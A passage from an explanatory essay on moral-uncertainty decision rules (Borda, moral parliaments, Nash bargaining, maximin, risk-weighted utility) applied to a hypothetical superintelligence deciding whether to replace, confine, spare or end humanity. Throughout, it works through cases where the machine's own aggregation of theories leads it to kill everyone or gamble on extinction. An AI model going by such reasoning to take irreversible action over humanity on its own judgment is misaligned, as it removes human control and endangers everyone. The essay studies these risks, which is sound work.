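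This may matter little for the simple artificial agents that researchers have programmed with voting rules, because those agents have few possible actions. A superintelligence could divide up its options in far more ways, and whoever set its measure could determine whether humanity survived.

### What a ranking leaves out

Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule implicitly gives ordinal theories the quantities they are supposed to lack. Suppose the rights view only ranks the options. The rule still treats the step from LEAVE to RESERVE as equal in size to the step from RESERVE to END, even though the first takes control of resources away from people and the second kills them all. Someone who denies that the steps have any size has no reason to accept that they are equal.

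MacAskill and colleagues say that Borda scores don't represent choiceworthiness and are only a way of reaching a decision. That answers the objection that the scores misdescribe ordinal theories, but they still determine what the machine does. A rule that gave five points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last would also use only rankings, and would choose LEAVE over REPLACE by 2.74 to 2.60, with RESERVE third on 1.90. The case for equal steps between ranks therefore depends heavily on the requirement that evenly balanced options tie.

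Tarsney suggests a pairwise alternative called the McKelvey uncovered set. Roughly, option A covers option B if A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other option. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. Tarsney argues that this mostly avoids MacAskill and colleagues' objection to Condorcet methods. But it would not protect people in the shared case, because REPLACE beats every other option and so covers them all, which makes it the only option the machine may choose.

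The Borda rule uses only a theory's ranking of the options, even when the theory also specifies how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two equally probable theories score three options at 10, 9 and 0 and at 0, 90 and 100. The middle option is nearly the best on both theories, but the Borda rule produces a three-way tie. In the shared case, the rule ignores how close RESERVE is to REPLACE on the total view (99 against 100). If the other three credences keep their proportions, RESERVE wins only when the machine's credence in the total view is between about 39 and 52.5 per cent, compared with about 15 to 98 per cent under expected choiceworthiness with equal scales.

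MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend Borda scores only for ordinal theories, which rank options without scoring them. As Tarsney emphasises, theories differ in structure as well as content, so the machine needs a way to combine rankings with numerical scores. It could first combine the numerical theories with one another and then hold a vote between the result and the ordinal theories. But MacAskill and colleagues show that, under this procedure, an agent whose credence in a theory falls can end up choosing an option that the theory ranks higher. They tentatively prefer to combine all the theories in one step, giving the Borda scores of ordinal theories and the scores of numerical theories the same variance.

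If only the rights view is ordinal in the shared case, this method gives RESERVE 0.59, LEAVE 0.17, REPLACE −0.04 and END −0.72, with equal measures. RESERVE would still win if END were removed, with 0.32 to REPLACE's −0.13. People are much safer than under a simple Borda vote, because the machine now considers how little value is lost on the total view by choosing RESERVE. They would lose that protection if the total view also gave only a ranking of the options.

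Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that an agent should compare and combine theories according to their content, including the claims that explain or justify their verdicts. This would give the machine a reason not to treat taking people's resources and killing everyone as equal steps. But part of the total view's content is that every happy life adds the same value. If the machine finds a way to compare that value with the wrong of killing, astronomical numbers of happy lives could again let the total view override the other theories.

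### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule based only on rankings has some serious defect. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, which in this case are the theories. He showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Consistent rankings.** Whatever the voters' rankings are, the rule produces a complete ranking of the options without cycles.
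- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks A above B, so does the rule.
- **Independence.** Whether the rule ranks A above B depends only on how each voter orders those two options.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preferences the rule always follows, whatever the others prefer.

Each of the rules below gives up at least one condition.

| Rule | Choice in the shared case | Condition it gives up |
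|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | REPLACE | No dictator, since the most probable theory always prevails |
| Plurality voting | LEAVE | Independence, and unanimity for options that no theory ranks first |
| Pairwise majority voting | REPLACE | Consistent rankings, since cycles can occur |
| Borda rule | RESERVE | Independence |

The Simpson–Kramer method avoids cycles by giving up independence. The theorem does not apply to maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed common scale, because that rule uses more than rankings. But if the theories are normalised over the available options, the comparison of two options again depends on the others, which is how adding TORMENT could lead the machine to choose REPLACE.

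The ban on dictators seems less compelling when the voters are theories because, as Sepielli pointed out, one can't be unfair to a theory. Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of methods for combining rankings, and says that for a single decision-maker this is a matter of rational choice, not of ethics or political philosophy as such. A defender of My Favourite Theory could therefore accept a dictator without being unfair to anyone, though the rule would still have its other problems.

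Independence is the condition that matters most for the Borda rule. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that it is too strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. He relaxes it just enough to allow this and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies the weaker version along with several other conditions that virtually all voting rules meet. The Borda rule treats the number of places between two options in a person's ranking as a sign of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

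That can be a poor guide for the machine. The rights view ranks RESERVE second, END third and REPLACE last. If animals have rights too, END could come last and REPLACE third. REPLACE would then gain 0.26 points and beat RESERVE by 1.98 to 1.90. Under the Borda rule, becoming convinced that animals have rights could therefore lead the machine to kill everyone, even though it thought killing people was no less wrong than before.

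## Moral parliaments: bargaining, default outcomes and shares of representation

Under the Borda rule, the machine only has to count points from each theory's ranking, but a moral parliament adds negotiation. The machine imagines an assembly where delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to the machine's credence in it. It then does whatever the assembly would decide after the delegates had traded votes and looked for compromises.

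Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and worked on it with the philosopher Toby Ord. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty: Towards a Solution?*, he called it a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". Later writers made it more definite in different ways. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) used a formula from economics to predict what the theories would agree on. Newberry and Ord worked out a voting procedure for the parliament. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) replaced the parliament with a market.

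### Negotiating over a lottery

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and can swap votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A party with 51 per cent of the seats can't ignore the others, because they still have a 49 per cent chance of getting their way. Even a small minority's votes change the odds, so larger parties have reason to bargain with it.

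Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie is the only permissible choice on her favourite theory, which has 40 per cent of her credence and counts only human welfare. The linguine is permissible on theories with a combined credence of 50 per cent, and the curry on theories with only 30 per cent. But most delegates strongly object to the pie, some strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry.

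In the shared case, a parliament of 100 has 44 delegates for the total view, 26 for the rights view, 20 for the human-centred view and 10 for the suffering-focused view. Without a deal, each delegate votes for the option that is best on their theory. The lottery then gives REPLACE a 44 per cent chance, LEAVE 46 per cent and END 10 per cent. The table shows each theory's average score under this lottery, its score if the machine chose RESERVE, and its average score if all but the suffering-focused delegates voted for RESERVE.

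| Theory | Lottery without a deal | RESERVE for certain | 90% RESERVE, 10% END |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total view | 53.2 | 99 | 89.1 |
| Rights view | 47.0 | 90 | 82.0 |
| Human-centred view | 50.4 | 60 | 54.0 |
| Suffering-focused view | 36.4 | 30 | 37.0 |

The delegates of the first three theories, who hold 90 per cent of the seats, all do better by voting for RESERVE than by taking their chances, while the suffering-focused delegates, who hold the other 10 per cent, do better by voting for END. If the machine really held the lottery, it would have a 10 per cent chance of ending all sentient life.

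Newberry and Ord remove this danger by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. The delegates still have an incentive to compromise, but an option with very little support can't be chosen by chance. RESERVE wins by 90 votes to 10, so humanity survives.

The delegates' false belief protects people here. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, the total view's 44 delegates and the suffering-focused view's 10, who all prefer REPLACE to RESERVE, could agree on REPLACE and win by 54 to 46. The lottery they expect prevents this alliance, because a 54 per cent chance of REPLACE and a 46 per cent chance of LEAVE is worth only 32.4 on the suffering-focused view, less than its delegates could get by voting for END.

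Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, while the beliefs of imaginary delegates can simply be stipulated. But someone who thinks the machine should act on majority opinion could ask why it should follow a vote that would have had a different result if the voters had known the rules.

Deals also have to be binding. Once the others have promised to vote for RESERVE, the total view's delegates could raise their average score from 89.1 to about 89.5 by switching back to REPLACE. The rights and human-centred delegates would gain by switching to LEAVE. If they all broke their promises, the result would be the original lottery, which is worse than the deal on all three theories.

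The power to propose new options may matter more than the voting procedure. Suppose a delegate proposes a version of RESERVE with strong safeguards against suffering, which scores 97 on the total view, 89 on the rights view, 58 on the human-centred view and 40 on the suffering-focused view (invented figures). These scores are all higher than the averages in the last column of the table, so all 100 delegates should vote for it, and it would then win even if a real lottery decided the outcome.

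Another advantage of the parliament, according to Newberry and Ord, is that some versions can choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness never would. Suppose there are two equally credible theories and three options. The first theory scores the options at 100, 0 and 45, and the second scores them at 0, 100 and 45. No exchange rate between the theories gives the third option the highest expected choiceworthiness. But delegates who expected a fair lottery between the first two options would each expect an average score of 50, so they would also reject the compromise unless they disliked risk. The argument therefore gives little support to Newberry and Ord's own preferred version.

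### When one theory has most of the seats

If the delegates know that the option with the most votes will win, those who represent a theory with more than half the seats don't have to bargain. The 51 delegates of a total view, for example, would choose REPLACE. Newberry and Ord regard this dictatorship of the majority as the main fault of ordinary plurality voting.

Under their procedure, a majority still has a reason to compromise. Suppose the total view has 60 per cent of the seats and the other theories share the rest in their original proportions. Without a deal, its delegates would expect an average score of about 66.6, because other theories would win the lottery 40 per cent of the time. They would much rather have RESERVE, and would still prefer it until their share reached about 98.5 per cent. At that point, the certain loss of one point outweighs the small risk of losing the lottery.

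How finely the machine divides its theories does not affect the vote on humanity. The 44 delegates for the total view would vote the same way whether they all represented one theory or three versions that disagree about insects.

Each theory's share of seats matches the machine's credence in it, so the delegates have an interest in what the machine learns about ethics. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a philanthropist who is 60 per cent confident in one theory and 40 per cent in another, and suspects further study would leave him at 50 per cent in each. Plant worries that delegates who stood to lose influence would oppose the study. But someone who expects to end up at 50 per cent should already be at 50 per cent. Delegates certain of their own theory should also expect honest inquiry to support it, so they might all vote for more study. If waiting did little harm, their votes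 could give a superintelligence a reason to delay REPLACE and END, which it could never undo.

### What happens if the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt calculate the result of negotiations with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It depends on the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the theories reached no agreement. For each option A, the machine works out how much better A is than the disagreement point on each theory, raises each gain to the power of its credence in that theory, and multiplies the results:

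N(A) = (CW<sub>1</sub>(A) − d<sub>1</sub>)<sup>p₁</sup> × (CW<sub>2</sub>(A) − d<sub>2</sub>)<sup>p₂</sup> × … × (CW<sub>n</sub>(A) − d<sub>n</sub>)<sup>pₙ</sup>

Here d<sub>1</sub> is the score of the disagreement point on the first theory. The machine chooses the option with the highest product, excluding any option that scores below the disagreement point on at least one theory. It may also choose a lottery between options. Economists call this formula asymmetric because the parties can have unequal bargaining power, which here comes from the machine's credences.

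The theories don't need a common unit. Multiplying the total view's scores by a million multiplies every option's product by about 437, so the same option wins. Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the winner either, because multiplying a gain to the power of 0.20 by the same gain to the power of 0.24 gives that gain to the power of 0.44.

The disagreement point matters enormously, however. In the shared case, four different defaults give these results:

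| If the theories don't agree | What the machine chooses |
|---|---|
| Every theory gets its own worst outcome | RESERVE |
| A lottery picks a theory to decide, with chances equal to the credences | 89% chance of RESERVE, 11% chance of END |
| The machine does nothing, which means LEAVE | LEAVE |
| The machine carries out REPLACE | REPLACE |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the first default the anti-utopia point. It usually isn't a possible outcome, because the worst outcome on one theory can be the best on another. In the shared case, every theory's worst score is 0, so any option that scores 0 on at least one theory has a product of zero. REPLACE scores 0 on the rights view, LEAVE on the suffering-focused view, and END on the total and human-centred views. RESERVE is the only option that scores above 0 on all four theories. Its product is about 77.5, and no lottery has a higher one.

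The machine still chooses RESERVE with certainty if its credence in the total view is anywhere between about 12 and 98 per cent, as long as the other three credences keep their proportions. The rule is also a form of risk aversion, because moving a theory's score away from zero counts for more than adding the same number of points to a high score.

The second default is the same lottery that Newberry and Ord's delegates expect. The suffering-focused view averages 36.4 under that lottery and gets only 30 from RESERVE, so its delegates would refuse RESERVE unless the others also offered some chance of END. A chance of about 9 per cent would leave the suffering-focused view no worse off than under disagreement, and the formula sets the chance at about 11 per cent, which leaves that view better off. If the machine couldn't use lotteries in its agreements, no option would be acceptable on all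 four theories, and the default lottery would go ahead, with a 54 per cent chance that the machine killed everyone. The version of RESERVE with safeguards against suffering would avoid both dangers, because it beats the default on every theory and the formula chooses it with certainty.

If the default outcome is LEAVE, people keep everything. LEAVE is the best option on the rights and human-centred views, so any other agreement would be worse on those theories, and the total view's delegates have nothing to offer in exchange for a change.

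The same logic is deadly for humanity if the default is REPLACE. The total view's delegates already have what they most want, so they can reject RESERVE even though it is only one point worse for them. This default could arise without anyone designing it. If another AI will replace humanity unless the machine intervenes, doing nothing leads to REPLACE, and the total view's delegates can block a rescue.

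If any of the four options, including END, were the default, the machine would choose it, because no other option or lottery is better on one theory without being worse on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that talk of theories bargaining is only metaphorical, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories disagreed. They propose choosing a disagreement point that makes the rule as a whole give satisfactory results. But someone who picks a default because it spares humanity has already decided that humanity should be spared.

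The anti-utopia point seems the least arbitrary of the four because it comes from the theories' own scores, but it can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the list again includes TORMENT, the option of keeping everyone in endless agony, the worst outcome under the rights and human-centred views falls from 0 to −1,900. Killing everyone then looks like a large improvement under both views, and REPLACE beats RESERVE by about 369 to 348.

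To avoid this kind of problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest working out each theory's worst outcome only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes any option that is worse than another on some theory and better on none. In their example, Abdullah is choosing between grants and receives an absurd application to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Another application is better on every theory he takes seriously, so the rat research shouldn't affect how he chooses between the rest. TORMENT is worse than RESERVE on all four theories, so the machine would ignore it and choose RESERVE again.

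The same remedy works for the normalised versions of expected choiceworthiness, which also chose REPLACE because of TORMENT, so it gives the Nash rule no advantage over them. The remedy would fail if some theory ranked an appalling option first, because that option would then be on the frontier.

A bad default can even give power to a theory that the machine thinks is almost certainly false. Suppose the machine has 99 per cent credence in the human-centred view, which scores LEAVE at 100 and END at 0, and 1 per cent in the suffering-focused view, which scores them the other way round. The default scores −10,000 on the human-centred view and 0 on the suffering-focused view. END already gives the human-centred view 10,000 of the 10,100 points it could gain, so its delegates have little left to bargain for, and the formula chooses END for certain.

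A theory might be able to benefit from threats. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to a tool that simulates moral parliaments, asks whether theories should be able to extort one another and how a model could formally prevent it. If delegates could choose what would happen when bargaining broke down, those representing the suffering-focused view might threaten something terrible for humans. Fixing the default outcome in advance prevents this, but someone has to choose that outcome.

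### Giving each theory its own property

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive their default from the idea that each theory owns something. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune. She should fund deworming pills for distant children according to one theory, and local soup kitchens according to another. If her credence is 60 per cent in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, many people would split the money 60–40. They call this Proportionality and note that large philanthropic organisations already use something like it.

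In Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If they reach no agreement, each spends their own share, and the resulting outcome is the disagreement point.

Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to the total view, which supports funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which supports funding contraception. Under each theory, spending all the money on the programme it supports is worth 10, spending it all on the rival programme is worth −10, and spending it all on bed nets against malaria is worth 3. Splitting the money equally between the two rival programmes is worth 0 under both theories, because their effects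 cancel out. Spending it all on bed nets is worth 3 under both, so the representatives agree to do that.

Much of what is at stake for a superintelligence is divisible in the same way. If it could reach 100 billion galaxies, the total view's representative could fill 44 billion of them with happy minds, the rights and human-centred representatives could leave 46 billion to people, and the suffering-focused representative could keep the last 10 billion empty. Humanity would have far more than the single galaxy Bostrom suggested, without anyone having to die.

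Survival can't be divided like this. Dividing humanity by share would let the total view's representative kill 44 per cent of people, or about 3.5 billion. That would be an atrocity on the rights view and gain almost nothing on the total view, since the matter that people use is a negligible part of a hundred billion galaxies. Whether people live also depends on what the owners may do with their property. A suffering-focused representative with a tenth of the universe could try to build weapons that would end all sentient life everywhere.

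If owners may use their shares to kill, the result depends on whether the other 90 per cent of the resources are enough to protect people from the suffering-focused representative's 10 per cent. If they aren't, the default is END, and no agreement could be better for that representative. The machine would then end all life because of a theory in which it has only 10 per cent credence.

A ban on killing would prevent this, and Kaczmarek and colleagues have a natural reason for one. They model their theory on markets with well-defined property rights, where owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to stab people. The machine's representatives also inherit only what belongs to the machine, which doesn't include people. But a ban on killing is the main demand of the rights view's representatives. A defender of the total view could object that they get it before the bargaining starts, without giving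 up anything in return. The property rules would then protect humanity whatever the representatives agreed.

When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. Before the draw, the representatives can agree what the winner will do. In their example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while leaving both open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. On Peter Singer's view, which counts the animals equally, tossing a coin between the shafts is worth 15 and leaving both open is worth 18. On Shelly Kagan's view, with each canary counting a quarter as much as a giraffe, the figures are 7.5 and 9. Both representatives therefore agree to leave the shafts open.

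Sometimes the representatives can't agree. Suppose an agent can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George in front of it, and has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires this and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Holding a real lottery would give George a 10 per cent chance of dying. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible here and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they offer a second version, in which the agent takes the option most likely to win after the representatives have made their contracts. This keeps George safe. It also removes the danger of END in the shared case, as Newberry and Ord's procedure does, because RESERVE is by far the most likely result of the bargaining.

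Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric form of Nash's formula, which multiplies the gains without raising them to the power of the credences. They consider the difference unimportant for their purposes, but it could matter to a machine deciding what counts as one theory. If it split the total view into three versions, the total view's gain would enter the product three times. The asymmetric formula avoids this triple counting.

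Separate shares also fit some agents better than others. Rethink Priorities points out that a charity's departments may control their own budgets, whereas it is odd to treat one person's beliefs as if each could act alone. Its tool finds contracts fairly rarely, and Rethink Priorities suggests as a rule of thumb that a compromise has to be at least half as good as each theory's favourite. RESERVE meets this standard on the total, rights and human-centred views, where it scores 99, 90 and 60, but not on the suffering-focused view, where it scores 30.

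### One bargain or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to bargaining concerns where one decision ends and the next begins. Their example is Jenny, who faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories:

- Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk.
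- Common-sense morality strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours helping homeless people.

If the theories bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the question that matters less to it, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade. Under the Nash rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the default, Jenny should toss one coin to decide whether to kill someone and another to decide where the money goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how the choices are grouped the problem of small worlds.

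RESERVE is itself a trade of this kind, because it answers two questions at once. One is whether to kill humanity for the small share of resources that people need, and the other is whether to use the rest of the universe for new minds. Suppose the machine divides its credence equally between the total view and the rights view. Killing humanity gains one point on the total view and loses 90 on the rights view, while using the rest of the universe gains 79 on the total view and loses 10 on the rights view. The machine chooses RESERVE if it bargains over both questions together, but if it takes them one at a time, it tosses a coin to decide whether to kill humanity.

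Newberry and Ord note that narrow decisions can add up to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than some other series. Only a single decision about everything the agent will ever do would fully prevent this, and that is far too complicated for a person. They recommend using a parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

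Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more definite answer, which they call decisionism. On this view, an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. No ordinary person can settle the rest of their life in one decision, but nearly anyone in Jenny's position could settle both of her questions together, so she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk. Decisionism applies particularly well to a superintelligence, because a machine that can plan the use of whole galaxies could surely consider killing people and using the rest of the universe as parts of one plan.

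A later parliament could undo this decision. Suppose the machine agrees to RESERVE and fills the rest of the universe with happy minds. If it then calls a new parliament to decide what to do with humanity's share, the rights view's delegates have nothing left to offer, because they already gave up their claim to the other galaxies. The total view's delegates want the last one per cent, and with a majority of the seats they could take it in a simple vote.

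According to Plant, a stronger theory's representatives could often overpower a weaker theory's, but they have an incentive to keep their agreements because they will want the other side's cooperation later. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating is the better choice if the players meet only once, but cooperation can be better if they keep meeting. This incentive would weaken as the machine ran out of important decisions, and disappear if the fate of humanity's reserve were the last one. RESERVE is safe only if later parliaments cannot overturn it.

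In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Besides the problem of small worlds, they disliked that the Nash rule treats a coin toss between two extreme options as no worse than a compromise with the same average scores. In the version published in 2024, they called it an open question which approach was better.

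Their small-worlds objection also applies to some versions of expected choiceworthiness. If the machine rescales the theories separately for each question so that their ranges are equal, killing humanity and sparing it tie in the example with equal credences, as they do under the Nash rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite unpublished work in which Lloyd finds a small-worlds problem in normalised expected choiceworthiness too. A fixed common scale avoids the tie, because the 90 points that killing loses on the rights view outweigh the one point it gains on the total view. But a fixed scale also allows astronomical stakes to dominate the decision.

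Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer expected choiceworthiness and think the most plausible reason to resist it is swamping, which they call fanaticism, though they are unsure whether it is really a fault. Fanaticism matters a great deal for humanity, because under expected choiceworthiness, astronomical stakes could make even a reserve of one galaxy in a hundred billion too large a sacrifice. Under the Nash rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the default, the total view would lose only one part in a hundred billion of its possible gain to the same reserve, however many lives the universe could hold. A smaller reserve therefore makes agreement easier. With REPLACE as the default, by contrast, even a reserve of a single planet would be too large for the total view's delegates to accept.

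## Rules that guard against the worst case

The Nash rule is cautious about options that score badly on some theory. Other rules are cautious more directly, by giving extra weight to an option's worst results. An option can go badly for two reasons. Moral risk is the risk that an option is bad because a certain moral theory is true. Empirical risk is the risk that it turns out badly because of ordinary facts, such as whether a future civilisation will be happy.

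An agent can be averse to moral risk but not empirical risk, or the reverse. Suppose a machine has equal credence in two theories and must choose between two options. The first will certainly score 80 on one theory and 20 on the other. The second is a coin toss, where heads gives those scores and tails swaps them. Both options average 50 overall. A machine averse only to moral risk prefers the toss, because the toss averages 50 whichever theory is true. A machine averse only to empirical risk prefers the first option, because its scores don't depend on a coin. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, show that even theories built on expected values can differ in their attitudes to the two kinds of risk, and identify four such theories.

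### Three cautious rules

Under maximin, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices, as in an example from Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. Under maximin she should go to Shapwick Heath, where the worst result is 49 species instead of 0. Under minimax regret she should go to Leighton Moss, because the most she could miss by going there is 49 species, compared with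 51 if she goes to Shapwick Heath.

Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed in 2013, is less extreme than maximin. The agent starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU(A) = u<sub>1</sub> + r(P<sub>2</sub>) × (u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + … + r(P<sub>n</sub>) × (u<sub>n</sub> − u<sub>n−1</sub>)

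Here u<sub>1</sub> is the worst outcome, u<sub>n</sub> is the best, and P<sub>2</sub> is the probability of getting at least u<sub>2</sub>. The risk function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of improvement counts for only 25 per cent, so Leighton Moss is worth 25 to Sheila and she goes to Shapwick Heath.

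Each rule has some appeal under moral uncertainty. Maximin needs no credences, which helps if the machine has no good reason to prefer a credence of 44 per cent to one of 34. It also suits irreversible choices. Minimax regret doesn't penalise an option for scoring low on a theory if every other option scores just as low on that theory.

The case for Buchak's theory comes from choices that many people find reasonable and that expected utility theory can't explain. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes a famous example, the Allais paradox, as a lottery with 100 tickets. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing in either case, most people prefer ten tickets that pay $5 million to eleven that pay $1 million. Under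 expected utility theory the 89 tickets should make no difference, because they pay the same under both options in each choice. Buchak's theory allows both preferences because it lets an agent care about losing a guarantee.

To apply these rules across moral theories, the machine treats each theory as a possible circumstance and its credence in that theory as the probability. In the shared case, with every theory on a scale from 0 to 100 and r(p) = p², the rules give the following results.

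| Option | Worst score | Largest regret | Risk-weighted value | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REPLACE | 0 | 100 | 27.8 | 52.0 |
| RESERVE | 30 | 70 | 70.7 | 82.0 |
| LEAVE | 0 | 100 | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| END | 0 | 100 | 2.2 | 12.6 |

RESERVE ranks first under all three rules. Its risk-weighted value starts at 30, its lowest score, which comes from the suffering-focused view. The machine has a 90 per cent chance of scoring at least 60, a 70 per cent chance of at least 90 and a 44 per cent chance of 99. Weighting each gain by the square of its probability gives 30 + 0.81 × 30 + 0.49 × 30 + 0.1936 × 9, or about 70.7.

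Aversion to moral risk makes humanity somewhat safer here. If the other credences keep their proportions, RESERVE has the highest risk-weighted value when the machine's credence in the total view is between about 9 and 99 per cent. Under expected choiceworthiness, the range is about 15 to 98 per cent. Under maximin, RESERVE wins whatever the four credences are, as long as none is zero. It also wins without END, which it needed to win under the Borda rule.

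### What the scales contribute

Maximin and minimax regret must agree here because every theory's best option scores 100, so their agreement is less significant than it looks. An option's regret under each theory is 100 minus its score, which means the option with the highest minimum score also has the lowest maximum regret. The two rules can disagree only if someone changes the scales.

Maximin's choice depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 200 from all the total view's scores doesn't change the theory or which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. But REPLACE's worst score is then −100 and RESERVE's is −101, so maximin now chooses REPLACE, and everyone dies.

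Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between a theory's scores, but scaling up those scores can still change the result. Multiplying the total view's scores by more than 100 makes RESERVE's one-point loss on that view the largest regret, so the machine chooses REPLACE. Expected choiceworthiness has a similar threshold of about 69, but a lower credence in the total view would raise it. Minimax regret ignores credences, so the theory with the largest regret determines the choice, and even a one-in-a-billion credence in the total view would then be enough for the machine to kill everyone.

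The risk-weighted rule is the last to change its recommendation, at a multiplier of about 223. That is only about three times the threshold for expected choiceworthiness, which gives little protection when estimates of the number of future lives differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. If *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) is right that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless, none of these thresholds has a correct value, and maximin cannot be applied because an option has no worst score across theories.

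Rescaling each theory to run from 0 to 100 makes the multipliers irrelevant, but the scores then depend on which options are listed, as they did for expected choiceworthiness. If TORMENT is added, REPLACE's score on the rights view rises from 0 to 95, because killing everyone is so much better on that view than torturing them. REPLACE's worst score is then 60, on the suffering-focused view, while RESERVE's is still 30. Maximin, minimax regret and the risk-weighted rule all switch to REPLACE, the last by 89.4 to 85.6. If options that are worse than some other option on every theory are excluded, all three rules choose RESERVE again.

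Unlikely theories cause a further problem for maximin. Suppose the machine gives a credence of one in a billion to a theory on which confining people to a reserve is the worst thing it could do to them. Every option now scores 0 on some theory, so maximin permits all four, including REPLACE and END. The added theory has almost no effect on the risk-weighted rule. A machine using maximin would need to decide which theories are too improbable to count, and humanity's survival could depend on where it set the cut-off.

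### Caution between theories and the coin toss

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule belongs with these cautious rules. Whichever option has the highest product also has the highest logarithm of that product, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log N(A) = p<sub>1</sub> log(CW<sub>1</sub>(A) − d<sub>1</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub> log(CW<sub>n</sub>(A) − d<sub>n</sub>)

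This is an expected value that uses the logarithm of each theory's gain instead of the gain itself. Doubling a gain adds the same amount to its logarithm wherever it starts, so raising a theory's gain from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising an equally credible theory's gain from 50 to 100. The Nash rule is therefore averse to moral risk. It is not averse to empirical risk, because the machine averages each theory's gain over the possible facts before taking the logarithm.

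Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is unsure whether to give his money to fight poverty or to improve the lives of animals. Many people in his position want to split it. The Nash rule can justify splitting even if every pound does the same amount of good, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is the wrong combination, because they doubt that people who like to split their donations would accept the coin instead.

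Suppose the machine has equal credence in the total view and the rights view, and can choose only between REPLACE and LEAVE. Each option is the best on one theory and the worst on the other. If the default is each theory's worst outcome, the Nash rule recommends a fair coin toss, which has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Maximin, minimax regret and the risk-weighted rule also recommend the toss if the machine applies them to each theory's average score, because the toss scores 50 on both theories, while REPLACE and LEAVE each score 0 on one of them. So a machine that is cautious only about moral risk can treat gambling with humanity's survival as the safe choice.

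A natural correction is to make the machine cautious about empirical risk too. That brings a different danger.

### How caution about the future can favour extinction

In an invented example, human survival has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a terrible future worth −100, a 97 per cent chance of a neutral one worth 0 and a 2 per cent chance of a wonderful one worth +100. Extinction is worth 0. The machine is certain of the moral theory behind these values, so all its uncertainty is empirical.

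The expected value of survival is +1, which is better than extinction. But with r(p) = p², the value of survival is −100 + 0.9801 × 100 + 0.0004 × 100, or −1.95, so the machine should prefer extinction. This is because the 1 per cent chance of the terrible future gets a weight of nearly 2 per cent, while the 2 per cent chance of the wonderful one gets a weight of only 0.04 per cent. A much less cautious machine should also prefer extinction, since the result is the same for any risk function p<sup>k</sup> with k above about 1.14.

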